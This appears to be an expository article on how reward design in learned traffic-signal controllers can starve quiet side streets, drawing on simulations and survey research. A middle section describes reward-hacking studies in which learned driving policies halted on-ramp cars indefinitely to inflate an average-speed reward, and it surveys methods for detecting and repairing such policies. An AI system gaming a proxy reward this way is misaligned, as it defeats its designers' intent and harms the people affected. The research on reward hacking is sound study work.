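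Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) note in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* that discounting is used partly because it generally makes learning easier. They derive a limit on how much average reward a policy can lose from being trained with discounting. A designer can avoid the problem by training for average reward per step instead, as *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (2020) does.

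### Waits that have no end

A threshold of four cars is never reached if the queue cannot hold a fourth car. Suppose the side street is a short turn lane with room for three, and the reward counts only cars in that lane. With a discount factor of 0.95, three cars that never move reduce the total discounted reward by at most 300, while serving them would reduce it by 335. The best policy under this reward therefore never gives them a green, which is the most severe grade of starvation.

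A wait can also become endless when traffic becomes sparse. Suppose a controller has learned from daytime traffic to serve the side street when two cars are waiting. Late in the evening, one car arrives and no other follows. If the controller observes only the number of cars and the current phase, it can't detect that no second car is coming. Without discounting, an endless wait adds unlimited delay, so a controller given the evening arrival rate would serve the lone car.

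Liu and Gayah (2022), in *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay*, describe how max-pressure signals that rely on vehicle counts need more cars to arrive before they favour a quiet approach. They cite work on a similar problem in wireless networks, where some data flows suffered excessive delay because no further packets arrived behind them.

### More traffic than the intersection can serve

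So far, the intersection has had enough capacity for all arriving traffic. When it does not, some queue must grow, and the signal can only determine which one.

Suppose that in the rush hour 0.9 cars per second arrive on the main road and 0.15 on the side street. Each second of green releases one car on the main road but only half a car on the side street, which has one lane. Ignoring changeovers, the main road needs green for 90 percent of the time and the side street for 30 percent, which is more than the signal can provide. If the main road gets its full 90 percent, the side-street queue grows by 6 cars per minute, whereas if the side street gets its full 30 percent, the main-road queue grows by 12. Minimising total delay therefore favours the main road, where each second of green releases more cars. Helbing and Mazloumian reach the same result for throughput, finding that above capacity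 the road that discharges faster gets all the green it can use and the other gets what remains.

Work on this problem goes back to the early 1960s. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions*, a US government review, describes how Gazis minimised total delay over a whole rush hour for an intersection with two phases. At first, the phase with the higher flow gets its maximum green and the other gets its minimum. Later the signal swaps them so that the neglected queue can clear. Gazis extended the method to two intersections in *Optimum Control of a System of Oversaturated Intersections* (1964) and again found that the best settings are at the limits of the permitted range.

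In Gazis's solution, the disadvantaged phase still receives its minimum green in every cycle. An acyclic learned controller has no such minimum, so the same objective can reduce that phase's green time to zero.

A lone side-street car is even worse off when main-road traffic alone exceeds capacity. The formula for K no longer works, because the main-road queue never clears between interruptions. Stopping the main road for 15 seconds holds back 15 cars, and the queue stays 15 cars longer until it clears after the rush hour. If that takes another half hour, the interruption adds 15 × 1,800 = 27,000 vehicle-seconds of delay. Leaving the lone car at red for the same half hour adds only 1,800. Unless more than 15 cars collect on the side street, total delay is lowest if they all wait until the main-road queue clears.

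Engineers met this problem before they used reinforcement learning. The FHWA review describes a program by Park, Messer and Urbanik that searched for good signal timings in congested networks. In a second version, they changed its objective to stop it from causing unrealistic delays for movements with low demand. *A Technique for Control of Traffic at Critical Intersections* (1969) had proposed a different goal of keeping both queues equally long in proportion to the road space available for them, so that a few cars in a short lane can count as much as a long queue on the main road.

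### Situations that are rare in training

Each policy above is optimal for a given reward. A trained controller only approximates the optimal policy, and the approximation is least accurate in situations that were rare in its training.

Many controllers store recent decisions and their results in a memory and learn from random samples of it. The memory in the IntelliLight study by Wei and colleagues held 1,000 decisions, or about 83 minutes of traffic. At the invented intersection, only about 17 side-street cars would arrive in that time. If the controller has stopped serving the side street, almost all its evidence about doing so comes from random exploratory actions. IntelliLight took such actions in 5 percent of its decisions.

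Wei and colleagues warn that the most common combinations of phase and action then dominate the memory, and the controller makes bad decisions in the others. They kept a separate memory for each combination and drew the same number of samples from each. When one road had six times as much traffic as the other, this reduced the average queue from 0.91 to 0.61 vehicles. When both roads had equal traffic, the average queue grew slightly, from 0.21 to 0.26 vehicles. These results support their explanation that the imbalance caused the problem, but the averages cover both roads and so don't show how much the quieter one gained. *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of memory for an intersection in Hangzhou.

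A controller also learns little about long queues and long waits if it avoids them in training. If the side street never held more than five cars during training, the controller has to extrapolate when 20 are waiting, which neural networks do badly. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can lead to queues that keep growing. In one experiment, a learning algorithm chose which of two queues to serve and tried to keep the average queue short. About 40 percent of its choices were to serve an empty queue. In all the paper's main queueing experiments, the queues kept growing when the algorithm's only objective was to keep the average queue short.

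Pavse and colleagues attribute the failure partly to chance. A burst of new arrivals can follow a good decision, and a lull can follow a bad one, which makes it hard for the algorithm to distinguish good decisions from bad. The invented intersection also presents this difficulty. With no discounting, holding the first car instead of serving it at once reduces total delay by only 75 vehicle-seconds on average, over a period in which about 240 main-road cars arrive. If those arrivals are random, a controller could easily learn the wrong rule. It might serve the lone car at once, which would benefit the driver, or hold it until a third or fourth car arrives.

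The test was also harsher than normal training for traffic signals. The algorithm started with random decisions and had to learn during one endless run, whereas a designer can clear the roads in a simulator and start again. Restarting prevents queues from growing out of control, but gives the controller even less experience of long queues.

Several methods address this weakness. Pavse and colleagues added a penalty for queue growth and compressed large queue lengths before the network received them, so that a queue of 1,000 looked closer to a queue of 100. *RL-QN* (2020) applies its learned policy only while queues are below a set limit and switches to a simple fixed rule above it. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024) combines a neural network with a conventional policy that keeps queues under control. Like max-pressure,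 these methods are designed to keep queues finite, which does not guarantee a green for a lone car.

### Training runs that end too soon

A real signal operates indefinitely, but training usually consists of separate runs. *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* argues that signal control has no natural end point. Even an empty network does not mean the controller has finished, since the roads may be empty only because demand has fallen.

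If the training method counts no delay after a run ends, a lone car that arrives at the invented intersection with 400 seconds left can add at most 400 vehicle-seconds to the total, less than the 450 added by serving it. Leaving a lone car at red therefore produces less counted delay in the last seven and a half minutes of every run. In a one-hour run, that is an eighth of the controller's experience. Unless its observations include the time remaining, the controller can't tell those minutes from the rest, and it may learn to leave lone cars at red throughout the hour.

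Stopping a run early because the queues have grown too long can do more damage. Suppose a run normally lasts an hour, and a good policy keeps an average of 10 cars waiting, for a total penalty of 36,000 car-seconds. A bad policy lets the queue grow steadily from zero to 100 cars in ten minutes, when the simulator stops the run. Its total penalty is only 30,000 car-seconds, so training favours the policy that causes the jam. Designers can prevent this by adding an estimate of the penalty still to come when a run stops.

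### Telling a bad reward from bad training

A controller can neglect a side street for different reasons, but its behaviour looks much the same in each case. One way to find the cause is to add a rule that forces a green for the side street, leave everything else unchanged, and compare long runs with and without the rule. The comparison should measure both the discounted reward that the controller was trained to maximise and the undiscounted total delay.

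| Cause of the neglect | Effect of the forced green on discounted reward | Effect on total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training failed to find a better policy | Improves | Usually falls |
| Heavy discounting | Worsens | Falls |
| Total delay itself favours the main road | Worsens | Rises |

Suppose a controller at the invented intersection is trained without discounting and never serves the side street. The queue there grows without limit, so any regular green would improve the controller's reward, and the fault lies in the training. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy waits until four cars have queued before it serves the side street. Forcing a green for each car as it arrives would reduce the discounted reward but cut the added delay from 1.88 to 1.5 vehicle-seconds per second, so the designer should raise the discount factor.

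The controller that waits for two cars, by contrast, has learned correctly and looks far enough ahead. Its five-minute wait results from minimising total delay, since forcing it to serve every car immediately would raise the added delay from 1.25 to 1.5. The extra penalty that Pavse and colleagues use would not help here, because they designed it to leave the best policy unchanged. To shorten the wait, the designer has to change the reward or limit what the controller may do.

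## What experiments have found

The calculation for the invented intersection assumes steady main-road traffic and a controller that has found the best policy. Simulations of real streets make neither assumption, but most studies report one average over all vehicles, which a few neglected drivers barely change. Only a handful report side roads separately from main roads or give results for each movement.

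### An arterial road in Esslingen

In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) simulated Schorndorfer Strasse, an arterial road with five signalised intersections in Esslingen am Neckar, Germany. They built the model in SUMO from traffic data for a weekday afternoon peak in March 2024 and ran each controller 20 times with different random traffic. None of the controllers learns, but the researchers tuned the settings to minimise average delay, which is much the same goal as a total-delay reward.

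One controller repeats a fixed cycle and another uses max-pressure. The third, SCOSCA, imitates SCOOT and SCATS as closely as published descriptions allow, since their exact workings are trade secrets. After each cycle, SCOSCA compares how fully each phase used its green time and gives more green time to the phase that used it most fully.

The table shows averages over the 20 runs. Delay covers a vehicle's whole trip, which can include several red lights. Feeders are the smaller roads that join the arterial, and each vehicle counts towards the road where its trip began. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in delay between vehicles. It is 0 if every vehicle has the same delay and approaches 1 if a few vehicles have nearly all of it.

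| Controller | Vehicles served | Average delay (s) | Median, arterial (s) | Median, feeders (s) | Longest delay (s) | Gini, arterial | Gini, feeders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOSCA | 12,135 | 127 | 115 | 138 | 878 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| SCOSCA, first fairness change | 12,470 | 114 | 98 | 129 | 852 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SCOSCA, second fairness change | 12,191 | 129 | 115 | 140 | 808 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
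| Max-pressure | 10,438 | 145 | 133 | 164 | 1,247 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Fixed cycle | 7,462 | 325 | 318 | 338 | 2,677 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Feeder traffic had the longer median delay under every controller. The gap was 31 seconds under max-pressure and 22 under SCOSCA, and the longest delay under max-pressure averaged almost 21 minutes. Riehl and colleagues explain that max-pressure can neglect some phases almost entirely because it responds only to current queues or flow differences. SCOSCA has a built-in correction, since a phase that already gets a lot of green tends to leave some of it unused and so does not get more.

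Fixed-cycle control complicates this explanation. It gives every phase a green in every cycle, yet it did worst on every measure in the table, with a longest delay of about 45 minutes. The likely reason is that it lacked capacity. It got 39 percent fewer vehicles through than SCOSCA, so queues probably grew too long to clear in one green, and drivers had to wait through many cycles. A guaranteed green limits the wait only for cars near the front of the queue. Median delays on the two kinds of road were closest under the fixed cycle, at only 19 seconds apart, but both were more than five minutes.

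Riehl and colleagues also made two changes to SCOSCA to treat drivers more fairly. The first reduces the extra green for the fullest phase if vehicles facing a red light have waited a long time in total. The reduction grows exponentially with that waiting time, but it can at most cancel the extra green. With this change, average delay fell by 10 percent. Median delay fell by 9 seconds on the feeders and 17 seconds on the arterial, so the gap between them widened from 22 seconds to 31. Riehl and colleagues nonetheless conclude that feeder traffic suffered less discrimination, which fits the Gini values but not the medians.

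The second change helps a vehicle that has just missed its green. If the vehicle would wait longer than a set threshold, the controller takes a fixed number of seconds from the current phase, adds them to the vehicle's own phase and reverses the transfer in the next cycle. It can do this at most once every two cycles at each intersection. The longest delay fell from 878 to 808 seconds, and the average barely changed. The drop may be due to chance, because the longest delay varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 323 seconds under the original SCOSCA, and the results table does not mark the difference as statistically significant.

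The benchmark covers one road at one time of day. A second breakdown in the paper also conflicts with the figures above. Under SCOSCA, it gives average delays of 135 seconds for arterial traffic and 141 for feeder traffic, both higher than the 127-second average for all vehicles. The breakdown therefore cannot be used to determine which road had the longest individual delays.

### A learned controller, movement by movement

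The Esslingen controllers follow hand-written rules. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tests a learned controller that minimises the summed delay of all vehicles, and reports results separately for eight movements. The intersection is imaginary. Its main street has two through lanes in each direction, its cross street has one, and every approach has a left-turn lane. The controller chooses which pair of movements gets green next, subject to minimum green times and the standard rule that one street must finish before the other starts. The researchers compared the learned controller with actuated control, whose timings they optimised for each traffic pattern. Each test had ten two-hour runs.

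On traffic patterns from training, the learned controller gave every movement a shorter average delay than actuated control did. Delay fell by 23 to 32 percent on the cross street's four movements and by 11 to 14 percent for the main street's through traffic. Minimising total delay therefore does not have to make minor movements wait longer. The reward may have helped, since it probably penalises each vehicle's whole delay so far at every decision.

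In one test, a controller trained on three traffic patterns faced a new one, unlike any of them, with only 60 vehicles an hour in each of the cross street's left turns. The controller reduced delay on most movements but slightly increased it on those two turns. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which minimises delay for the whole intersection, so movements with very little demand "may receive less priority".

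Training is another possible explanation. In a different unfamiliar pattern, the controller trained on three patterns served the same two left turns slightly worse than a controller trained on one. Both had the same reward, so the difference must come from training. The test also provides little evidence about very quiet approaches, because at 60 vehicles an hour a car arrives every minute, five times as often as on the invented side street.

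### Green time for busy movements in Seoul

In a fixed cycle, every movement gets a green light, but the controller can still make some greens too short. Lee, Han and colleagues trained a controller to divide a fixed cycle among eight movements (*Effects analysis of reward functions on reinforcement learning for traffic signal control*, 2022). They tested it in a simulation of two neighbouring intersections in Seoul's Gangnam district, at Daechi Station and Dogok Station, using traffic counts from a Tuesday morning peak.

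The experiments compared three rewards. The simplest gives the controller one point if the average delay per vehicle has fallen since the last decision, and nothing otherwise. That average counts every vehicle equally, so a movement with three crowded lanes affects it more than one with a single, equally crowded lane. A per-lane version divides each movement's delay and traffic volume by its number of lanes before taking the average.

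The balanced version adds a measure of how evenly delay is spread, called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₈ pᵢ

where pᵢ is movement i's share of the total delay. H is 1 if all eight movements have the same total delay and 0 if one movement has all of it. The controller gets three points if the per-lane average delay falls and H rises. It gets one point if delay falls but H falls too, or if delay stays the same and H rises.

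In light traffic at Daechi Station, all three rewards kept the queues balanced. As traffic grew heavier, the controller with the simplest reward concentrated green time on the busy westbound and northbound through movements. Queues then grew on three movements with less traffic, two of them left turns. Dogok Station showed a similar pattern with larger differences, as these figures for heavy traffic show:

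| Reward | Average queue (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay per vehicle | 114 | 61 |
| Per-lane average delay | 77 | 22 |
| Per-lane average delay and balance | 71 | 18 |

The simplest reward produced the longest average queue and the most uneven queues, so neglecting the quieter movements did not make the intersection more efficient. This can happen because none of the three rewards measures how far delay falls. Cutting delay by one second earns the same point as cutting it by thirty, so the controller with the most points does not necessarily minimise total delay.

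The entropy term compares each movement's total delay rather than its delay per driver. Suppose a left turn carries 30 vehicles an hour and a through movement carries 600. If both have the same total delay, each driver turning left loses, on average, 20 times as much time as each driver going through. The term helps movements that have more than their share of the total delay, so it rarely helps a very quiet one.

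Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary limits on green time can hide the effect of the reward. At the real intersections, each through movement gets at least 40 seconds of green so that pedestrians can cross. With that minimum, results for the three rewards differed by less than 3 percent, so the researchers lowered it to 20 seconds to compare them. At Daechi Station, the real minimums and the yellows take up 116 seconds of the 160-second cycle, which leaves the controller 44 seconds to distribute. Lowering the minimum increases that to 84 seconds.

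Even then, every left turn had a minimum green of 10 seconds per cycle, so the most severe grade of starvation could not occur. The study measured queues and average delays, so it does not show the longest time any driver waited.

### Eleven rewards in Ingolstadt

In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2022), Koohy, Stein and colleagues simulated a network of signals in Ingolstadt, Germany, with a separate learning controller at each intersection. They tested 11 rewards, with 20 runs each, against MOVA, a commercial system common in Britain that extends greens when demand is high. They first used traffic based on real demand, then increased it by half. The table gives the average wait per vehicle for eight of the rewards and for MOVA.

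| Quantity the controller minimises, unless stated | Wait, normal traffic (s) | Wait, 50 percent more traffic (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait × queue length | 41 | 118 |
| Sum of waits, divided by the longest wait | 29 | 174 |
| Longest wait | 45 | 182 |
| Sum of waits | 34 | 186 |
| MOVA (not learned) | 163 | 220 |
| Queue length | 67 | 320 |
| Queue length squared | 63 | 329 |
| Pressure | 275 | 652 |
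| Average speed (maximised) | 1,282 | 1,380 |

In heavier traffic, four of the five rewards that include waiting time did better than MOVA, while both queue rewards did worse. Koohy and colleagues suggest that a controller rewarded only on queues will almost always favour the direction with the most traffic, so some cars crossing it wait a long time. A reward that includes the longest wait makes this less likely. Their explanation fits the theory, but they published averages for the whole network, not for separate movements, so the results do not show which cars waited.

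In Ingolstadt, adding weight to long waits also improved the average wait. This is surprising because a queue reward should minimise total waiting, so the added weight should, if anything, make the average worse. Discounting or imperfect training may explain the result. Each controller's decisions also changed the traffic that reached its neighbours while they were still learning, and Koohy and colleagues think that rewards based on waiting time made this traffic more predictable. The effect of controllers on their neighbours may also explain why the two average-speed rewards came last, although average speed had given the shortest waits at the single Manchester junction that Cabrejas Egea and colleagues studied.

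The top reward's lead in heavier traffic is less clear than it looks in the table, because a few bad runs raised some of the averages. In the median run, the average wait was 90 seconds when the reward was the longest wait multiplied by queue length, and 91 seconds when it was the normalised sum of waits. MOVA gave longer waits than either, but its results were far more consistent from run to run.

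SUMO's omission of unfinished trips may also distort the comparison. Koohy and colleagues noticed this and chose an increase of only 50 percent as a compromise, which probably reduced the problem without removing it.

Later designs also account for waiting time. *DeCoR* (2026) starts from the reward that multiplies the longest wait by the queue, applies it to pedestrians as well as vehicles, and compares penalties that grow linearly with ones that grow exponentially. *Beyond static snapshots* (2026) describes the neglect of quiet side streets under throughput rewards as well documented, and adds a waiting-time penalty to prevent it. The evidence from Seoul and Ingolstadt is less direct than that description implies, because neither study followed individual drivers on a quiet approach.

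### A car held on an on-ramp

In a simulation by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), a learned controller completely held back a minority of drivers, although it controlled cars rather than a traffic signal. Their paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking, in which a controller scores well on a flawed reward but does badly at the task its designers intended. In the simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous ones. The policy observes the position and speed of each autonomous car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

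The researchers defined a "true" reward that favours short average commutes and smooth driving, then trained the policy on a substitute, or proxy, reward that replaced commute time with average speed. The two rewards seem to have the same purpose, since faster traffic usually means shorter trips.

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on this proxy. Under policies with small networks, the autonomous cars merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Under those with larger networks, the autonomous cars stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for the few from the ramp, but the average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped cars never arrived. At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply.

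An invented example shows why the two rewards conflict. Suppose 40 cars on a highway are travelling at 20 metres per second, and letting one more car merge would mean all 41 travel at 19. If that car stands still on the ramp instead, the average speed of the 41 cars is about 19.5, so keeping it there gives a higher speed reward for as long as the traffic lasts.

Minimising commute time leads to a different result. Merging delays each of the 40 highway drivers by about 5.3 seconds, or roughly 210 vehicle-seconds in total. This total corresponds to the interruption cost K. Holding the car on the ramp causes more delay than merging once the car has waited three and a half minutes. If a gap in the traffic will let it merge freely within three minutes, making it wait is better even for commute time.

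The experiment's true reward is therefore also an average, so holding one driver back for the benefit of many can raise it too. The experiment tested what happens when speed replaces travel time, so it does not show that minimising total travel time leaves anyone stranded.

### Three kinds of error in a reward

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds. A misweighted reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. A reward with an ontological error uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as average speed for commute time. A reward with a scope error measures a quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For instance, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

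In a traffic signal's reward, too large a penalty for changing phase is a misweighting, a reward for average speed can be an ontological error, and a queue count that leaves out vehicles beyond the end of a short turn lane has too narrow a scope.

The researchers built nine flawed rewards across four environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. Five of the nine led to a policy with low true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly as the neural network grew. Three of the four traffic rewards failed this way. The fourth, which penalised acceleration too lightly, did no harm.

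Besides increasing network size, Pan and colleagues made controllers in the traffic environment more capable by letting them choose their acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. The experiment didn't test traffic signals, but a signal designer might similarly find that a reward works well with a simple controller and fails with a more capable one.

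Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy to compare with an unknown one, and it measured how differently the two would act in the same situations. For the speed reward, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. Two detectors averaged the difference over a run, one using the Jensen–Shannon measure of distance between probability distributions and the other using the Hellinger distance. A third used the range of the Hellinger distance.

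The table gives each detector's score, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Flawed reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
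| On-ramp, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic policy, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector was reliable on every task. On the task where speed replaced commute time, the two averaging detectors did little better than guessing. The samples were also small, and one of the researchers labelled the policies as acceptable or problematic. A traffic signal designer can run a simpler check by using a simulator to record how long each car waits.

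### Attempts to repair the on-ramp reward

Other researchers have used the same on-ramp to test ways of preventing reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing "base" policy encounters. They define reward hacking as training on the proxy that produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

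For traffic, the base policy imitates human drivers. When people drive normally, higher speeds and shorter commutes go together. The trained policy makes cars stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, which people hardly ever do, and the correlation no longer holds. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better.

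| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with penalty for unusual situations | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on average speed alone produced results about 25 times worse than human driving, while adding a penalty for unusual situations produced results better than human driving. Penalising unusual actions instead worked almost as well in traffic, with a score of −1.29.

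A designer could try the same approach with a learned signal, using actuated control as the base policy. Actuated control rarely leaves a detected car without a green for long, so the penalty for departing from it would discourage endless waits. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this. Their method also needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and it limits how far the learned controller can depart from that policy.

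Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers seldom know how closely their proxy matches the true reward. Their method considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting policies did better in the worst case than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

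In one version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst-case weights then show which quantities a policy is neglecting. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from training, in this case commute time. A signal designer who didn't think to include the longest wait would have the same problem.

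Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons of behaviour to correct a flawed proxy reward. Their program trains a policy on that reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, and a judge chooses the better of two runs. The program then learns a correction from these choices, mainly by lowering the reward where it was too high. If the judge prefers a run in which the ramp keeps moving, the correction makes blocking the ramp less rewarding.

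The method performed at least as well as every alternative in all four test environments. On-ramp traffic was the only one where it never outperformed all the alternatives by a statistically significant margin, and after two rounds of corrections it only matched a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the judge in these comparisons, using the true reward with some random error, instead of asking people. Their results show that comparisons can restore an average-based goal that the designer failed to write down. The experiment could not show whether human judges would accept a low average that depends on one driver's very long wait.

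### Evidence from real streets

All these results come from simulation. There is little field evidence on how long side-street drivers or pedestrians wait under learned signals, or even under the adaptive systems that cities have used for decades. Riehl and colleagues say that SCOOT and SCATS control more than 60,000 intersections, but they leave a comparison with real deployments to future work, for which they suggest using position data from vehicles on the road.

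Such data may miss the quietest movements. If one vehicle in 20 reports its position and 12 vehicles an hour use a side street, the street provides one record every 100 minutes on average. The signal itself is a better source, because at a fully actuated intersection the time between a call and the green that serves it is close to the head-of-line wait. Pedestrian button presses create similar records. A city could log these times for several weeks before and after installing a learned controller.

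Researchers would then need to summarise the waits without hiding the worst ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), a study of traffic that includes robot vehicles, proposes a measure called maximum starvation, the longest unbroken period in which an approach's average wait exceeds 60 seconds. If the average covers the cars waiting at that moment, a new arrival can end the period before anyone gets a green. For example, if one car has waited 100 seconds when another arrives, the average drops to 50.

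The same study also uses the 99th percentile of all waits, the value that only the longest 1 percent exceed. This is less sensitive to a single extreme case, but it can miss a neglected movement if that movement carries less than 1 percent of the traffic. Recording the longest head-of-line wait separately for each movement avoids both problems.

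## Whether total delay is the wrong objective

A long wait for one driver on a side street can shorten the waits of hundreds of other drivers. At the invented intersection, total delay is lowest when the controller waits for a second side-street car. This two-car rule adds an average of five minutes to the first driver's wait and saves each main-road driver just under a second. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile is partly an ethical question, but several of the arguments depend on facts that researchers can check.

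### The case for total delay

Total delay counts every minute equally, no matter who loses it. This is a reasonable default because a signal can't distinguish a driver going to hospital from one going to the shops. Anyone who wants to give side-street drivers more weight has to explain why their time matters more than other people's.

Most rewards count vehicles instead of people, so a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a car with one, and a pedestrian doesn't count at all. The literature review in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* covers 44 recent studies, of which only two include pedestrians or other modes of transport in the reward. The habit is older than learned control. According to NCHRP's *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, engineers in the United States have traditionally timed signals to minimise motor vehicle delay, often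 at the expense of people walking and cycling. The reward in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* instead penalises the number of delayed travellers, whether they are on foot, in cars or on public transport. Added up over time, this penalty works much like a queue length measured in people, so the objective is still a total, but it counts travellers instead of vehicles.

A saving of under a second is worth having even if nobody notices it, because small savings add up. A commuter who passes ten such intersections a day saves about 40 minutes over 250 working days. A city that ignored every loss of a second could make hundreds of small changes that together delay its drivers by hours.

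Long waits on a quiet approach can be defended this way only if they reduce total delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, the controller at the invented intersection makes side-street drivers wait longer and also increases total delay. In the Seoul simulation, the reward that concentrated green time on busy movements produced the longest average queue. A defender of total delay should also object to long waits like these, because they bring no overall benefit.

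Another argument is that drivers use many intersections, so someone who loses at one may gain at others. The economist John Harsanyi used a related idea to defend judging outcomes by their average. He argued that a person with an equal chance of being anyone affected would choose the outcome with the best average. At the invented intersection, that person would accept the two-car rule. Compared with serving every car immediately, the rule makes side-street drivers wait 150 seconds longer on average, since half of them wait five minutes and the other half hardly at all. It saves each main-road driver 0.94 seconds. A driver who uses both roads breaks even with 160 trips along the main road for every exit from the side street. There are 240 main-road cars for each side-street car, so the average driver waits less under the rule.

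Residents of the side street lose more time than they gain back on the main road because they use the side street so often. Someone who leaves by it every morning and then passes ten similar intersections on the main road loses 150 seconds at the side street and saves about 9 seconds on the main road. Over 250 mornings, the net loss is nearly ten hours. For a visitor who uses the side street twice a year, the losses may even out.

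### How heavy a long wait feels

A total-delay reward penalises the fifth minute at a red light no more than the first. If the fifth minute is worse, even a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit regardless of who receives it, should reject total delay as a measure of what drivers lose.

Zhang, Xie and Levinson (2009), in *Illusion of motion*, asked 69 people in Minneapolis–St Paul to rank 16 freeway trips with different waits at the entrance ramp. Participants showed some tolerance for waits of under five minutes, but gave each minute more weight as the wait grew, and judged long waits to be up to 12 times as onerous as time in motion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that minimising perceived travel time is probably more appropriate than minimising actual travel time.

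Ordinary traffic signals may have a similar effect. In *Perception of Waiting Time at Signalized Intersections*, Wu, Levinson and Liu (2009) surveyed people online about an arterial with three intersections. A quadratic curve fit the relation between actual and perceived waits better than a straight line did. Respondents also preferred to split their waiting between intersections, even if that made the total up to 30 seconds longer.

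At the invented intersection, a modest difference in how delays are weighted can change the best rule. Holding the first car saves 450 seconds of short delays on the main road but adds one long wait of 300 seconds. If a second of the long wait counts more than 1.5 times as much as a second of the short delays, the controller should serve each car immediately.

Surveys may overstate how much people mind waiting, though. *Weighting Waiting* compared a conventional computer survey with trips in a driving simulator. In the survey, a minute of ramp delay was 1.6 to 1.7 times as onerous as a minute on the freeway. In the simulator, freeway delay was more onerous than ramp delay.

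Perceived time can also add weight to the delays on the main road. Van der Bijl (2010), in *Individual users' perception of signalised intersections*, showed 159 people videos filmed from the driver's seat and asked them to estimate their waits. They overestimated both short and long waits, and judged medium ones about right. A reward based on these estimates would count a main-road driver's short wait as longer than it was, which strengthens the case for not interrupting the main road's green. According to *Car drivers' perception and acceptance of waiting time at signalized intersectons* (2011), a wait seems shorter to drivers who move up and stop several times than to those who stand still throughout. This puts a lone side-street driver at a disadvantage, because the first car in a queue must stand still.

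Van der Bijl then used the survey to predict how acceptable drivers would find different signals. In simulation, left-turning and side-road drivers waited longer under Utopia, a controller that optimises a whole network, than under separately controlled signals, and overall acceptance was lower. Stronger coordination along the main road raised acceptance there and reduced it on the side roads.

### When people stop waiting

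Some people run a red light when the wait is long. Huan and Yang (2014), in *Waiting Endurance Time Estimation of Electric Two-Wheelers at Signalized Intersections*, filmed riders of electric bikes and scooters at six intersections in Beijing. Of 961 who arrived at a red light, 560 rode through it. Those 560 waited less than 26 seconds on average, but this average leaves out riders who got a green before they gave up. To include them, Huan and Yang used survival analysis, a method for estimating how long something lasts when some observations end early. They estimate that 13 percent of riders would wait less than a second, half would wait less than 49 seconds, and a quarter would wait 100 seconds or more.

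Studies of pedestrians give similar limits. *A Geographical and Temporal Risk Evaluation Method for Red-Light Violations by Pedestrians* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 881 violations among 4,586 pedestrians observed in Suzhou, and cites earlier research recommending that waits not exceed 50 seconds. *Modeling of Safe Braking Distance Considering Pedestrian Psychology and Vehicle Characteristics* cites a limit of 40 to 50 seconds. In the United States, FHWA's *Capacity Analysis of Pedestrian and Bicycle Facilities* rates the likelihood of non-compliance as low when the average delay is under 10 seconds and very high when it is over 60.

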